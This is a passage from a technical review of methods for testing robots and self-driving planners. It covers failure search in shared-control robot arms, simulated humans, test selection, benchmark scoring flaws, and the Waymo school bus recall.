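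One descriptor was the distance from the target bottle to the nearest other bottle, in 25 intervals. The second was either the user's variation, √(Σdᵢ²), where dᵢ is the i-th sideways shift, or the user's "rationality", an estimate of how directly the commands point at the target. Each search used 10,000 simulations and was run five times. The alternatives were random sampling and CMA-ES, an optimiser that samples from a normal distribution and keeps moving it towards the worst cases. The table gives the share of cells filled, then the sum of the times in those cells, in seconds.

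| Descriptors | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3%, 3,464 | 24.8%, 4,540 | 62.8%, 10,128 |
| Distance and variation, two bottles | 48.4%, 7,782 | 38.9%, 7,422 | 63.0%, 11,216 |
| Distance and variation, three bottles | 41.9%, 7,586 | 34.5%, 7,265 | 57.4%, 11,204 |

The total favours MAP-Elites because the algorithm is designed to increase it. In the second row, the average per filled cell is 7.1 seconds for MAP-Elites, 6.4 for random sampling and 7.6 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES therefore found the slowest runs per cell on average, but MAP-Elites had the highest total because it filled more cells.

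Random sampling does badly because nearly all users with five random shifts are about equally clumsy. Their variation can range from 0 to 11 cm, but it averages 6.3 cm with a standard deviation of 1.3 cm. A user with a variation below 1 cm appears about once in 19,000 samples, so most random searches of 10,000 runs contain no such user.

The most surprising failure involved a simulated user who steered almost perfectly. One bottle stood close behind the other, and the user steered towards the far one, but the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the cost function, which drops when the arm is close to a bottle. As the arm passed the near bottle, the algorithm calculated that this was almost certainly the target and pulled the arm towards it. The user was pushing only gently by then, so the two inputs cancelled out. Removing the drop in cost let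 the arm reach the right bottle. It also fixed a less surprising failure, in which a very clumsy user led the arm to the wrong bottle.

The policy blending tests used one bottle and one obstacle on a table. The arm hit the obstacle when the user and the robot steered around opposite sides of it. With one possible target, policy blending gives the robot's command a weight of 0.6 and the user's a weight of 0.4. If the robot commands 10 cm/s to the left and the user commands 10 cm/s to the right, the arm moves left at only 2 cm/s and may not clear the obstacle, though either command alone would have been safe. Hindsight optimisation avoided these collisions, which earlier theoretical work had predicted for policy blending.

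As with other searches for failures, the share of cells with a failure doesn't measure the failure rate, because the algorithm tries to fill every cell, even those that represent rare users.

### Wrong guesses and awkward reaches

Reaching for a bottle takes seconds, but many shared tasks take minutes, so 10,000 simulations take a long time to run. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces most of the simulations with predictions from a surrogate model. In the paper's main task, a person puts labels on three packages while a robot arm stamps them. The arm predicts which package the person is heading for and goes to a different one.

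The surrogate is a neural network that first predicts which parts of the workspace the person and the arm will occupy, then uses this to predict how long the task will take. A quality diversity search fills an archive using only these predictions. The program then simulates some of the archived cases, stores the results in a second archive and retrains the network on them. The network is often wrong early on, but the search tends to pick cases that score well because of its errors, so simulating those cases reveals the errors and retraining corrects them.

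Nikolaidis describes a further change to the archive. All runs that hit the time limit have the same score, so a search that looks for worse and worse scores has no direction once it reaches them. The improved version gives each cell a threshold t and rewards a new case of score f by f − t. After each new case in the cell, it updates the threshold to

t ← (1 − α)t + αf.

With α = 0.1, a threshold that starts at zero and repeated time-outs of 10 seconds, the rewards are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on. The search stays with one kind of failure for a while, then moves to cells it has visited less.

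In the labelling task, Bhatt and colleagues used the highest probability that the arm assigned to a wrong package as one descriptor. This descriptor separates delays caused by a wrong guess from other delays, which need different repairs.

In one case, the arm was delayed because it guessed too late which package the person was heading for. The person had finished with package 1 and the arm with package 3. The arm still had to stamp packages 1 and 2, and package 2 was closer. Its rule was to go to package 2 if the person was heading for 1 or 3, and to package 1 if the person was heading for 2. If all three are equally likely, there is a two-thirds probability that the person is heading for 1 or 3, so the arm set off for package 2. The person was going there too, and the arm had to come all the way back. The arm could avoid this by waiting for clearer evidence, or by no longer counting packages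 that the person has already labelled.

In another case the probability of a wrong package never rose above 0.3, and the arm guessed correctly. It moved in a straight line between two work areas and came close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so it had to stop and plan again. Better guessing would not prevent this, so an engineer would have to change the path or move the packages.

After 10,000 simulations, the surrogate-based searches had higher archive totals than random sampling in all three comparisons and higher totals than MAP-Elites in two. They also saved time on the labelling task, but on the joystick task, where a simulation lasts only seconds, training the network took more time than it saved. Some of the first apparent failures were bugs in the simulation. In one, small errors in the file describing the arm kept the simulated arm from reaching packages that the real arm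 could reach.

### An instrument that pivots about a fixed point

Many combinations of surroundings and movements are physically impossible, and simulating them wastes test runs. Bhatt and colleagues repair these cases by moving the objects the smallest total distance that makes the scene possible. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a way to choose test inputs that rarely produce impossible cases.

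Their robot withdraws a needle from an eye. As in keyhole surgery, the instrument has to pivot about the small opening it enters through, or it will damage the surrounding tissue. The tests model the eye as a fixed sphere with a forbidden shell and one permitted channel, and the patient doesn't act.

The robot has five motors, and most combinations of motor positions would move the instrument off its pivot. Three numbers can describe every allowed starting position: two angles for the needle's direction and one for its depth. Jiang and colleagues use these numbers as the test inputs and remove in advance the values that the motors cannot reach, so every candidate is valid. When they drew random x, y and z coordinates for the needle's tip instead, only 4.8% of the positions were valid.

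Jiang and colleagues divided the range of the three numbers into 5,075 cells and compared grid, random and genetic selection of tests. The grid put one test in each cell, while random and genetic selection each had four runs of 4,603 tests. They then grouped the failures by the regions the tip passed through up to its first violation. In one group, for example, the tip went from inside the eye straight into forbidden tissue. In another, it left safely through the channel and then touched the eye from outside.

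| Selection | Tests | Cells reached | Failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
| Random | 18,412 | 52% per run | 624 | 6 |
| Genetic | 18,412 | 12% per run | 16,477 | 7 |

The grid covered every cell but missed four kinds of failure, because tests within one cell can end differently. This doesn't show that random selection is better, since it had over three times as many tests. Only 15 of the 624 failures from random selection were of the five rarer kinds. At that rate, 5,075 random tests would produce about four of these failures, and the grid produced three. The genetic search also had an advantage, because it used knowledge of risky regions from earlier trials to choose its first tests.

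The choice of coordinates made a clearer difference. Random tests in x, y and z coordinates produced 943 failures, more than the 624 in the table, but all 943 were of the most common kind.

Jiang and colleagues also compared a controller with a known bug to a repaired one. The bug appears only when two motors are near their limits. Random tests gave almost the same failure rate for both controllers, 3.3% with the bug and 3.4% without. Genetic selection ran about 14 times as many tests near the limits as random testing did. Its failure rates were 91.3% with the bug and 89.5% without, a gap larger than the variation between its runs.

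A second trial used a seven-joint Kinova arm and 68,334 cells, and compared only two methods, the grid and random selection. It checked planned motions without executing them. The failure rates were similar, at 16.5% for the grid and 17.2% for random selection. With slightly more tests than cells, random selection reached 63.8% of the cells, close to the 63.5% expected if each test is equally likely to fall in any cell. Neither robot used a learned planner, but the method needs only a way to run the system and check the resulting motion.

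### Do simulated people cause the same failures as real ones?

Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures they found on a real arm with real joystick commands. Bhatt and colleagues reproduced four of theirs by having a person copy the simulated person's movements. These trials show that the arm fails when someone acts in a particular way, but they don't show that anyone would act that way unprompted.

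With the two bottles in a row, the arm came free when the user pushed as hard as possible towards the far bottle. Fontaine and Nikolaidis concluded that a real user could always get there eventually, but would have to work against the robot. In their pilot studies, users did push harder when they wanted to correct the arm. The simulated user pushes according to the distance to the next point and doesn't react to being stuck. The ten-second time-out therefore comes partly from the user model, though the wrong guess behind it is a real fault.

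Real people can also prevent a failure by stepping in. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a stapler instead of a water bottle. Someone in the room might stop it before it can correct itself. The study's 326 participants judged the robot online and couldn't intervene. A user model that can't stop the robot also leaves out this reaction.

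Recent studies have mostly checked whether simulated people resemble real ones. *PACT* (2026) uses ten simulated household members with different personalities. Participants could recognise the same simulated person across several activities and match behaviour to character descriptions more often than chance. The study also compared the simulated people's intentions with those of real people over several days. However, a believable daily routine does not guarantee that a simulated person will ever reach across the robot's arm at a dangerous moment.

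*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) comes closer because it compares the mistakes of real and simulated users. In a cooking simulator, 45 participants each worked with three software assistants, and simulated users did the same. The simulated users made the same types of mistake as the participants, such as skipping a step, repeating one, or assembling things in the wrong order, but they spoke to the assistants much more often. An assistant that goes wrong when its user stays silent would therefore look better with simulated users than with real ones. The assistants had no arms, so the study provides no evidence about collisions or reaching.

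*Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) compared two learned policies for taking objects from a person's hand on real hardware, one trained on synthetic human motion and the other on recorded motion. Eight participants tried both policies, then each did ten more handovers and guessed each time which policy the robot was using. They guessed right 60 times out of 80, far above chance, and three of them were right every time. They evidently noticed a difference, although the study concludes that the two policies perform closely. The difference need not mean that the policy trained on synthetic motion was worse. The handovers used ordinary household objects, not cases that a search had selected as likely failures.

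*HRIBench* (2026) tests learned manipulation policies on simulated people whose timing and movements vary. Only 786 of its 2,000 generated interactions passed both an automatic and a manual check that they were executable and correct. Such checks remove nonsensical interactions, but they may also remove the clumsy and mistaken actions needed to find failures. In the social navigation tool *SocRATES* (2024), a language model generates the behaviour of the people around a robot. Researchers in its user study said the tool was useful, but that doesn't establish that the simulated people behave realistically.

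Fontaine and Nikolaidis proposed a more direct test, in which experimenters place the objects where they stood in a failure from the archive, let participants act freely, and see whether their actions cause the same failure. None of these later studies does this. Bhatt and colleagues considered free interaction beyond their scope because the failures are rare and the robot could move in unexpected, unsafe ways. Those reasons are weaker for the two bottles, because experimenters can set up the rare arrangement by hand and an arm that stalls beside a bottle endangers nobody. A study with a few dozen participants could show how many people get stuck, how long they take to push harder, and whether the simulated user needs a rule for frustration.

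### Choosing a few physical trials

Evidence that simulation matches reality is stronger for robots than for people. *H2RBench* (2026) found a strong correlation between the success rates of manipulation policies in simulation and on a physical robot. But simulation still differs from reality in appearance and physics, so testers also need real trials, and each one takes someone's time to set up and reset.

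In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies of learned manipulation policies run fewer than 15 trials per task. Even 15 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. The team varied an object's position on the table, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, for up to 1,089 combinations. They ran 2,331 real trials over three tasks to use as a reference.

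Like Bayesian safety validation, Liao and colleagues' method uses a surrogate to choose each new trial, but it fits the surrogate to scores, which can range from 0 for complete failure to 10 for full success, rather than to passes and fails. One version picks the combination that would most reduce the overall uncertainty across all combinations, so it avoids unusual ones that reveal little about the rest. With a limit of 100 trials, the method typically saved 20 to 40 compared with random choice. That reduction is small compared with the factors of hundreds or thousands from importance sampling, but Liao and colleagues want to predict performance for every combination, not only to count rare failures.

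Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, add the cost of rearranging the scene. They score each possible experiment by

(expected information) / (λ × switching cost + 1),

where λ sets how much the cost matters. If λ is 1 and a new task costs 4 units to set up, it has to promise five times as much information as another trial of the current task. Their surrogate also uses the wording of the tasks, so a result for picking up an apple affects the prediction for picking up an orange. They tested the method by replaying existing results from real robots and simulations.

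Neither study had a person in the scene. Unlike a table, a person learns from each trial, so a second trial doesn't repeat the first. A participant who has seen the arm stall beside the near bottle, for example, will probably push harder the next time. *RFM-HRI* put its five trials in random order so that one kind of failure didn't always come first, but each participant still had only one first encounter. A tester who wants to know how people react to a surprise therefore has only 30 such trials to allocate among 30 volunteers.

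## Do results on recorded and simulated tests hold on the road?

A company with cars on the road can take test cases from its own recordings instead of inventing them. Almost all recorded driving is uneventful, so the hard part is finding the few segments worth testing. In 2025, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, released 4,021 such segments, each 20 seconds long. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WOD-E2E* how they chose the segments.

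### Finding hard cases in the logs

The scenes fall into eleven categories. Nine are kinds of situation: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris, special vehicles, and manoeuvres on single-lane and on multi-lane roads. Each of these has written criteria. For example, a cyclist case needs a cyclist who loses control nearby or a group of cyclists, and a debris case might have an animal, broken glass or a flooded road. A program checks the criteria against labels that Waymo's software has attached to the logs, such as the positions of road users and their predicted movements. The tenth category, "spotlight", holds scenes with rare objects that people picked out with the help of Google's language model Gemini, and the eleventh holds the remaining scenes.

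In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the program kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then threw out 70% of those because they weren't unusual, which left about 0.03% of the total.

The 0.03% is how often traffic meets the criteria, and it would change if the criteria did. It doesn't help a tester turn results on the set into a failure rate for all driving, because a planner that fails 5% of the segments may also fail in the 99.97% of driving that the set leaves out.

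Mining also misses some cases. If the car's software failed to notice an object, the program has no label to match, so mining is most likely to miss the cases that perception handled worst. The list of criteria matters as much here as it did for coverage measures. The criteria for special vehicles include only emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over. A school bus stopped with its lights flashing meets none of the listed criteria unless something else unusual happens around it.

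### Scoring a plan against human ratings

Planners in this test drive from camera images. Letting a planner leave the recorded path would require generating the images it would see there, which Xu and colleagues considered too expensive, so the test is open-loop. The usual open-loop score is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, which penalises a planner for going left around a fallen scooter when the recorded car went right. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a score based on human ratings.

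1. A rater watches the segment and marks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the problem is visible.
2. A prediction network generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment. A program groups them by driving decision and samples a varied handful, usually fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three of these, at least one of which must be good driving.
4. Each starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults coincide.

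The *Rater Feedback Score* then compares the planner's trajectory with the three rated ones. For a rated trajectory with s points, the planner earns

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0),

where m is the planner's distance from that trajectory divided by a tolerance. The calculation does this separately for the distance along the road and the distance to the side, and uses the larger ratio. At 11 m/s and above, the tolerance after three seconds is 4 m along the road and 1 m to the side, and after five seconds it is 7.2 m and 1.8 m. It shrinks at lower speeds. The planner gets the best of its three results at each of the two times, and the score is their average, raised to 4 if it is lower.

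These tolerances are loose for a car that has to stop. In the crosswalk case, at 10 m/s, they come to 3.8 m and 6.8 m along the road. Suppose the top-rated trajectory stops 3 m short of the pedestrian. A planner that brakes 0.35 s later stops 3.5 m further on, half a metre beyond where the pedestrian is standing. Its trajectory is still within both tolerances, so it scores 10 out of 10.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a plan that gets a perfect score even though it heads for the edge of the road in a turn. In another scene, neither the planner nor the top-rated trajectory gives way to a cyclist, although the recorded car did.

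The minimum score of 4 also narrows the range of possible scores. A planner that turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left still gets 4. Xu and colleagues describe six leaderboard entries in detail, all learned planners, and these score between 7.54 and 7.99.

### Traffic that cannot react

Closed-loop tests let the planner's mistakes build up, but someone has to decide what the other road users do. The simplest choice is to replay what they did in the recording. This works only as long as the planner drives much like the recorded car.

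A recording might show a car passing the crosswalk at a steady 10 m/s with another car 12 m behind it. A tester puts the planner in control of the first car and adds a pedestrian. The planner brakes correctly and stops after 13.3 m. The car behind replays its recorded motion, so it continues at 10 m/s and hits the planner's car after 2.5 seconds. If the benchmark counts every collision, the planner loses points for stopping. Counting only collisions that are the planner's fault avoids this penalty, but whatever happens in the simulation after the collision is meaningless.

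Many simulators therefore let the other cars follow a simple rule. A common one is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. This causes the opposite error. Because the simulated cars brake for whatever is in front of them, a planner can push into a gap without being hit. Sun and colleagues describe a bias in which "others always yield", so a planner can speed up where it should give way and still have a clean record.

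SemanticPlan, a benchmark from July 2026, tries to give other road users intentions of their own. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, started from about 80 unusual situations that annotators remembered from their own driving. The researchers dropped those that depend on appearance, such as potholes and snow-covered roads, because their simulator couldn't reproduce them. That left over 50 types, such as a pedestrian chasing a hat into the road or villagers drying their crops on half of it. Annotators wrote an instruction for each person involved and placed the people in several recorded scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives with its own simulator. The benchmark has over 230 test cases.

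A language model controls each simulated person. Every two seconds it receives the instruction, a description and picture of the surroundings, and the outcome of its last action. It outputs a direction, a speed and sometimes an action such as picking up a parcel, and a second network turns this into a smooth walking path. The model can also control drivers, but then it only issues commands such as "change lane", which the simulator carries out. The cars crashed far more often when the model plotted their paths itself.

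The part of the benchmark in which the people react live took 15.1 hours for three simulations of one simple planner, on a machine with eight graphics cards. To save computing time when comparing eight planners on the cases most likely to end in a collision, Gu and colleagues simulated the people in advance, saved three versions of each case and replayed them for every planner. That took 1.5 hours per planner, but the people again can't react to the planner, so a child who would have jumped back from a fast car keeps walking.

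### How rule-based and learned planners compare

The table gives the results for these collision-prone cases. Progress is how far the car gets along its route. Safety is zero if the car is at fault in a collision, and otherwise measures how well the car stays on the drivable road. The overall score is the average of progress multiplied by safety.

| Planner | Type | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
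| PDM Hybrid | rules with a learned part | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM Closed | rules | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO | learned | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| IDM | rules | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| PlanTF | learned | 0.861 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 0.604 | 0.432 | 0.258 |
| UrbanDriver | learned | 0.890 | 0.301 | 0.242 |

Apart from the hybrid, only one learned planner beat IDM, which is little more than a formula for keeping a distance. Diffusion Planner got furthest along its routes but was less safe than IDM. The learned planners were trained on nuPlan's ordinary driving and were not adapted to the new cases, so the results test how well they generalise. The gap of 0.007 between the top two planners is too small to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary.

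The replayed pedestrians may affect this ranking, because a planner that arrives earlier or later than the car in the saved run meets people who are responding to a car that isn't there. Rerunning these cases with live pedestrians for all eight planners would show whether the order changes, but nobody has done this.

Some cases in the live part of the benchmark require judgement as well as collision avoidance. For example, the car may have to obey a police officer or keep away from an injured person. Gu and colleagues tested only IDM and two versions of it that use a language model. Allowing the model to trigger a stop cut the penalty for entering places the car should avoid from 0.561 to 0.146. But it also cut progress from 0.600 to 0.395, and the overall score was lower than that of plain IDM. How a tester ranks the versions therefore depends on which of these figures they use.

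Good planners are harder to tell apart on ordinary cases. Sun and colleagues argued in June 2026 that simulation benchmarks are saturated, with the leading planners scoring near or above the reported human level. They blame limited scenarios, overly simple traffic behavior, and scoring rules that check for only a few kinds of event. The SemanticPlan scores support part of this argument. On harder cases, planners' scores spread out again, from 0.24 to 0.65, so the saturation comes from the ordinary cases rather than from simulation itself. The two papers are not fully independent, since Hang Zhao of Tsinghua University co-wrote both.

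### A rival to the rating score

Sun and colleagues instead propose judging a plan by whether it adds a danger that the recorded car's path did not have. They took 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset, leaving out those with an obviously uncertain future, those where the recorded car simply kept its speed, and those with faulty camera data. Annotators compared the two paths using a list of 32 threats drawn from California's driver handbook. Software agents and human reviewers then checked which threats applied.

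They found added threats in 65% of plans from Poutine, the top scorer among the six entries that Xu and colleagues describe, and in 51% of plans from RAP, another strong planner. Even among the plans with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a threat. Poutine's paths were closer to the recorded ones than RAP's on average, so Poutine would have scored better on the usual distance measure despite adding threats in more of its plans.

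The 65% is not a crash rate. The largest group of threats, which concerns driving quality, affected 33% of Poutine's plans. Threats of collision affected 17%, compared with 9% for RAP. The recorded path is also the standard by definition, so a planner that drove more safely than the recorded car would get no credit for it. Sun and colleagues describe a gap between planners and human driving, but Waymo collected the segments partly in autonomous mode, so its own software may have driven some of the "human" paths.

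Sun and colleagues argue that their measure also identifies hard scenes more reliably, because different planners should fail in the same difficult scenes. By their measure, Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP did. The two planners' worst tenths of scenes overlapped by only 25% when scored with the Rater Feedback Score.

This comparison is unfair because large sets overlap more than small ones even by chance. Before the final review, Poutine's set of threatening scenes contained 80 of the 151 scenes, so about 53% of RAP's set would have been in it even if the two sets were unrelated. The expected overlap between two randomly chosen tenths of the scenes is only 10%. When Sun and colleagues widened the Rater Feedback Score's selection to the worst half, a similar size to their own sets, the overlap rose to 70%, which removes most of the advantage.

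Sun and colleagues' strongest evidence is the individual scenes, where anyone can see that a plan with full marks drives towards the kerb. The labels are less certain. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and those three agreed on 79% of scenes. The other two were less consistent. Sun and colleagues think training the annotators would fix this, but they had no time to try it.

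### What happens when planners are tuned on the test

Scores on a fixed set of test cases become less reliable as a team reuses the set to choose between planner versions, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on 230 pass/fail cases, and every version would pass 60% of such cases in the long run. Each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be 66% on average. The team picks that version and reports 66%, but it will pass only 60% of new cases on average.

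Training a planner on the cases it failed makes those cases even less informative. For example, the crosswalk planner hits pedestrians who appear between 30.5 and 31.5 m away. A tester finds the failure at 31 m, and the team retrains the planner until it stops for a pedestrian at that distance. Repeating the test can't show whether the planner learned to stop throughout the band or only near 31 m. The test was informative the first time because nobody had chosen the planner for passing it. To find out whether the planner now stops throughout the band, the tester needs new cases, at 30.6 m or 31.4 m, that weren't used in retraining.

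Teams can also tune a planner to the scoring formula. Poutine's developers used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in reinforcement learning. AutoVLA, a planner of the same general type, used the distance to the recorded path as its reward and scored 7.56 against Poutine's 7.99. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the evaluation. But a score used as the reward is no longer an independent check on the planner. If a late stop within the tolerance earns full marks, training on that score won't penalize it.

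We don't know whether training on the score harmed Poutine. Sun and colleagues had to rebuild the planner, and their copy matches a lower-scoring variant called Poutine-Base, so the threats they found can't be attributed to that training.

Keeping a test's answers secret helps it stay useful for longer. Waymo published the ratings for its 479 validation segments but withheld those for the 1,505 test segments. Each leaderboard score still reveals a little about the hidden cases, so Sun and colleagues plan to keep changing the ones on their leaderboard.

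### From the simulator to the track

The most direct check on a simulator is to run the same chosen cases with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), on a test track with a dummy pedestrian and a car running Baidu Apollo. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

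A simulated failure was therefore a good reason to try a case on the track, though more than a third of these failures did not recur there. The 6.7% is more worrying, because testers have little reason to repeat a case on the track once it has passed in simulation. A company that repeats only its simulated failures will miss the cases that pass in simulation but fail on the track.

Agreement between simulated and real tests also depends on where the cases lie. Only two of Mullins's five boundary pairs fully matched the simulation when run in the water. A simulator that is right about nearly all ordinary cases can therefore still be wrong about half of the boundary cases, which testers most want to run.

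A tester can check without a real car whether a simulator gives the same result when a case is repeated. In SemanticPlan, the language model's answers are partly random, so the same instruction produces a different pedestrian walk each time. Gu and colleagues therefore ran each case three times, but three runs can miss a frequent failure. A planner that hits the pedestrian in one run out of three on average will still pass all three runs about 30% of the time. Saving the walks makes the test repeatable, but the pedestrian can then no longer react.

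The simulated people also don't always do what the case requires. For ten types of case, Gu and colleagues checked automatically whether the intended event took place, such as someone getting into a vehicle. It did in 89% of runs, but in only 65% with a smaller language model. A planner can pass one of the failed runs because the event never happened. The simulated people also moved faster than the pedestrians in the recordings, averaging 2.0 m/s compared with 1.0 m/s. Some of this is deliberate, because some cases call for running, such as chasing a hat, but it makes the scores a poor guide to ordinary crossings.

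Some comparisons also come from models and can't be checked on the road. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate depends on how the model assumes the driver approached, and a careful driver might not have been doing 17 mph with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, is examining how the car is meant to behave near schools in such conditions.

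### The school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and wait until it turns off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop and wait. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. By early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a student was still in the road in one of them.

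NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on the recall Waymo filed on 10 December, shows how a planner can go wrong when nobody has changed the faulty rule. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

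The fault appeared only when the old feature and the new predictions were used together in front of a stopped bus. Testing the old feature alone would have found nothing new, since it had not changed, and a test of the new predictions might have shown that they were more accurate on average.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and wrote a fix. After what the company calls "successful validation", it installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall report doesn't describe the validation. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

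The Austin district reported five incidents in November after Waymo had announced software updates, although some of those cars may not yet have had the fix. By late January 2026 the district's count was 23, and Blad reports that violations continued after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem) covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents took place after the date when Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

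NHTSA has opened a query but has yet to determine whether the fix was inadequate. One of its aims is to identify what caused the later incidents, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

One case shows why the planner may not be to blame. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

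The planner stopped, then moved off after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The board has not yet determined the cause. The car's perception software may have detected the signals with low confidence, or the system may request help too readily. Whatever the cause, a simulation with the planner, the bus and the children but no remote assistant could not have produced this failure.

The fix may have reduced incidents even if, as stated, most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November. There were roughly 36 school weeks between then and the query, four times as many. If the cars met the same number of buses each week, the fix could have prevented almost three-quarters of later incidents, and most incidents would still have come after it. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per bus encounter before and after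 it.

Waymo's reply has a similar weakness because it counts citations, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. This happened in the first known case, on 22 September 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the incidents Austin's schools alone had documented. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but it would be more informative alongside the number of buses the cars met and how many they passed.

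Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. At a low estimate of 2,000 a week, they had 18,000 encounters in the nine weeks before the fix. Austin and Atlanta had documented 25 incidents, which would be about one per 700 encounters. The true rate was probably higher, because NHTSA thought there had likely been other incidents. But at one in 700, the faulty software would still get through 1,000 random encounters without a failure about a quarter of the time. A clean run of that length is weak evidence that a fix worked. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or six incidents a week.

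Choosing cases that trigger the known fault is much more informative. The tester can take the recorded incidents and vary the position of the bus, the number of lanes and the traffic waiting behind. If the old software fails in many of these cases and the new software in none, the tester has good evidence that the fix removed that fault. Simply replaying the recordings isn't enough, because the fault depended on how the car predicted what the bus and the drivers behind would do if the car stayed. In the recordings the car drives on, so they don't show what would have happened.
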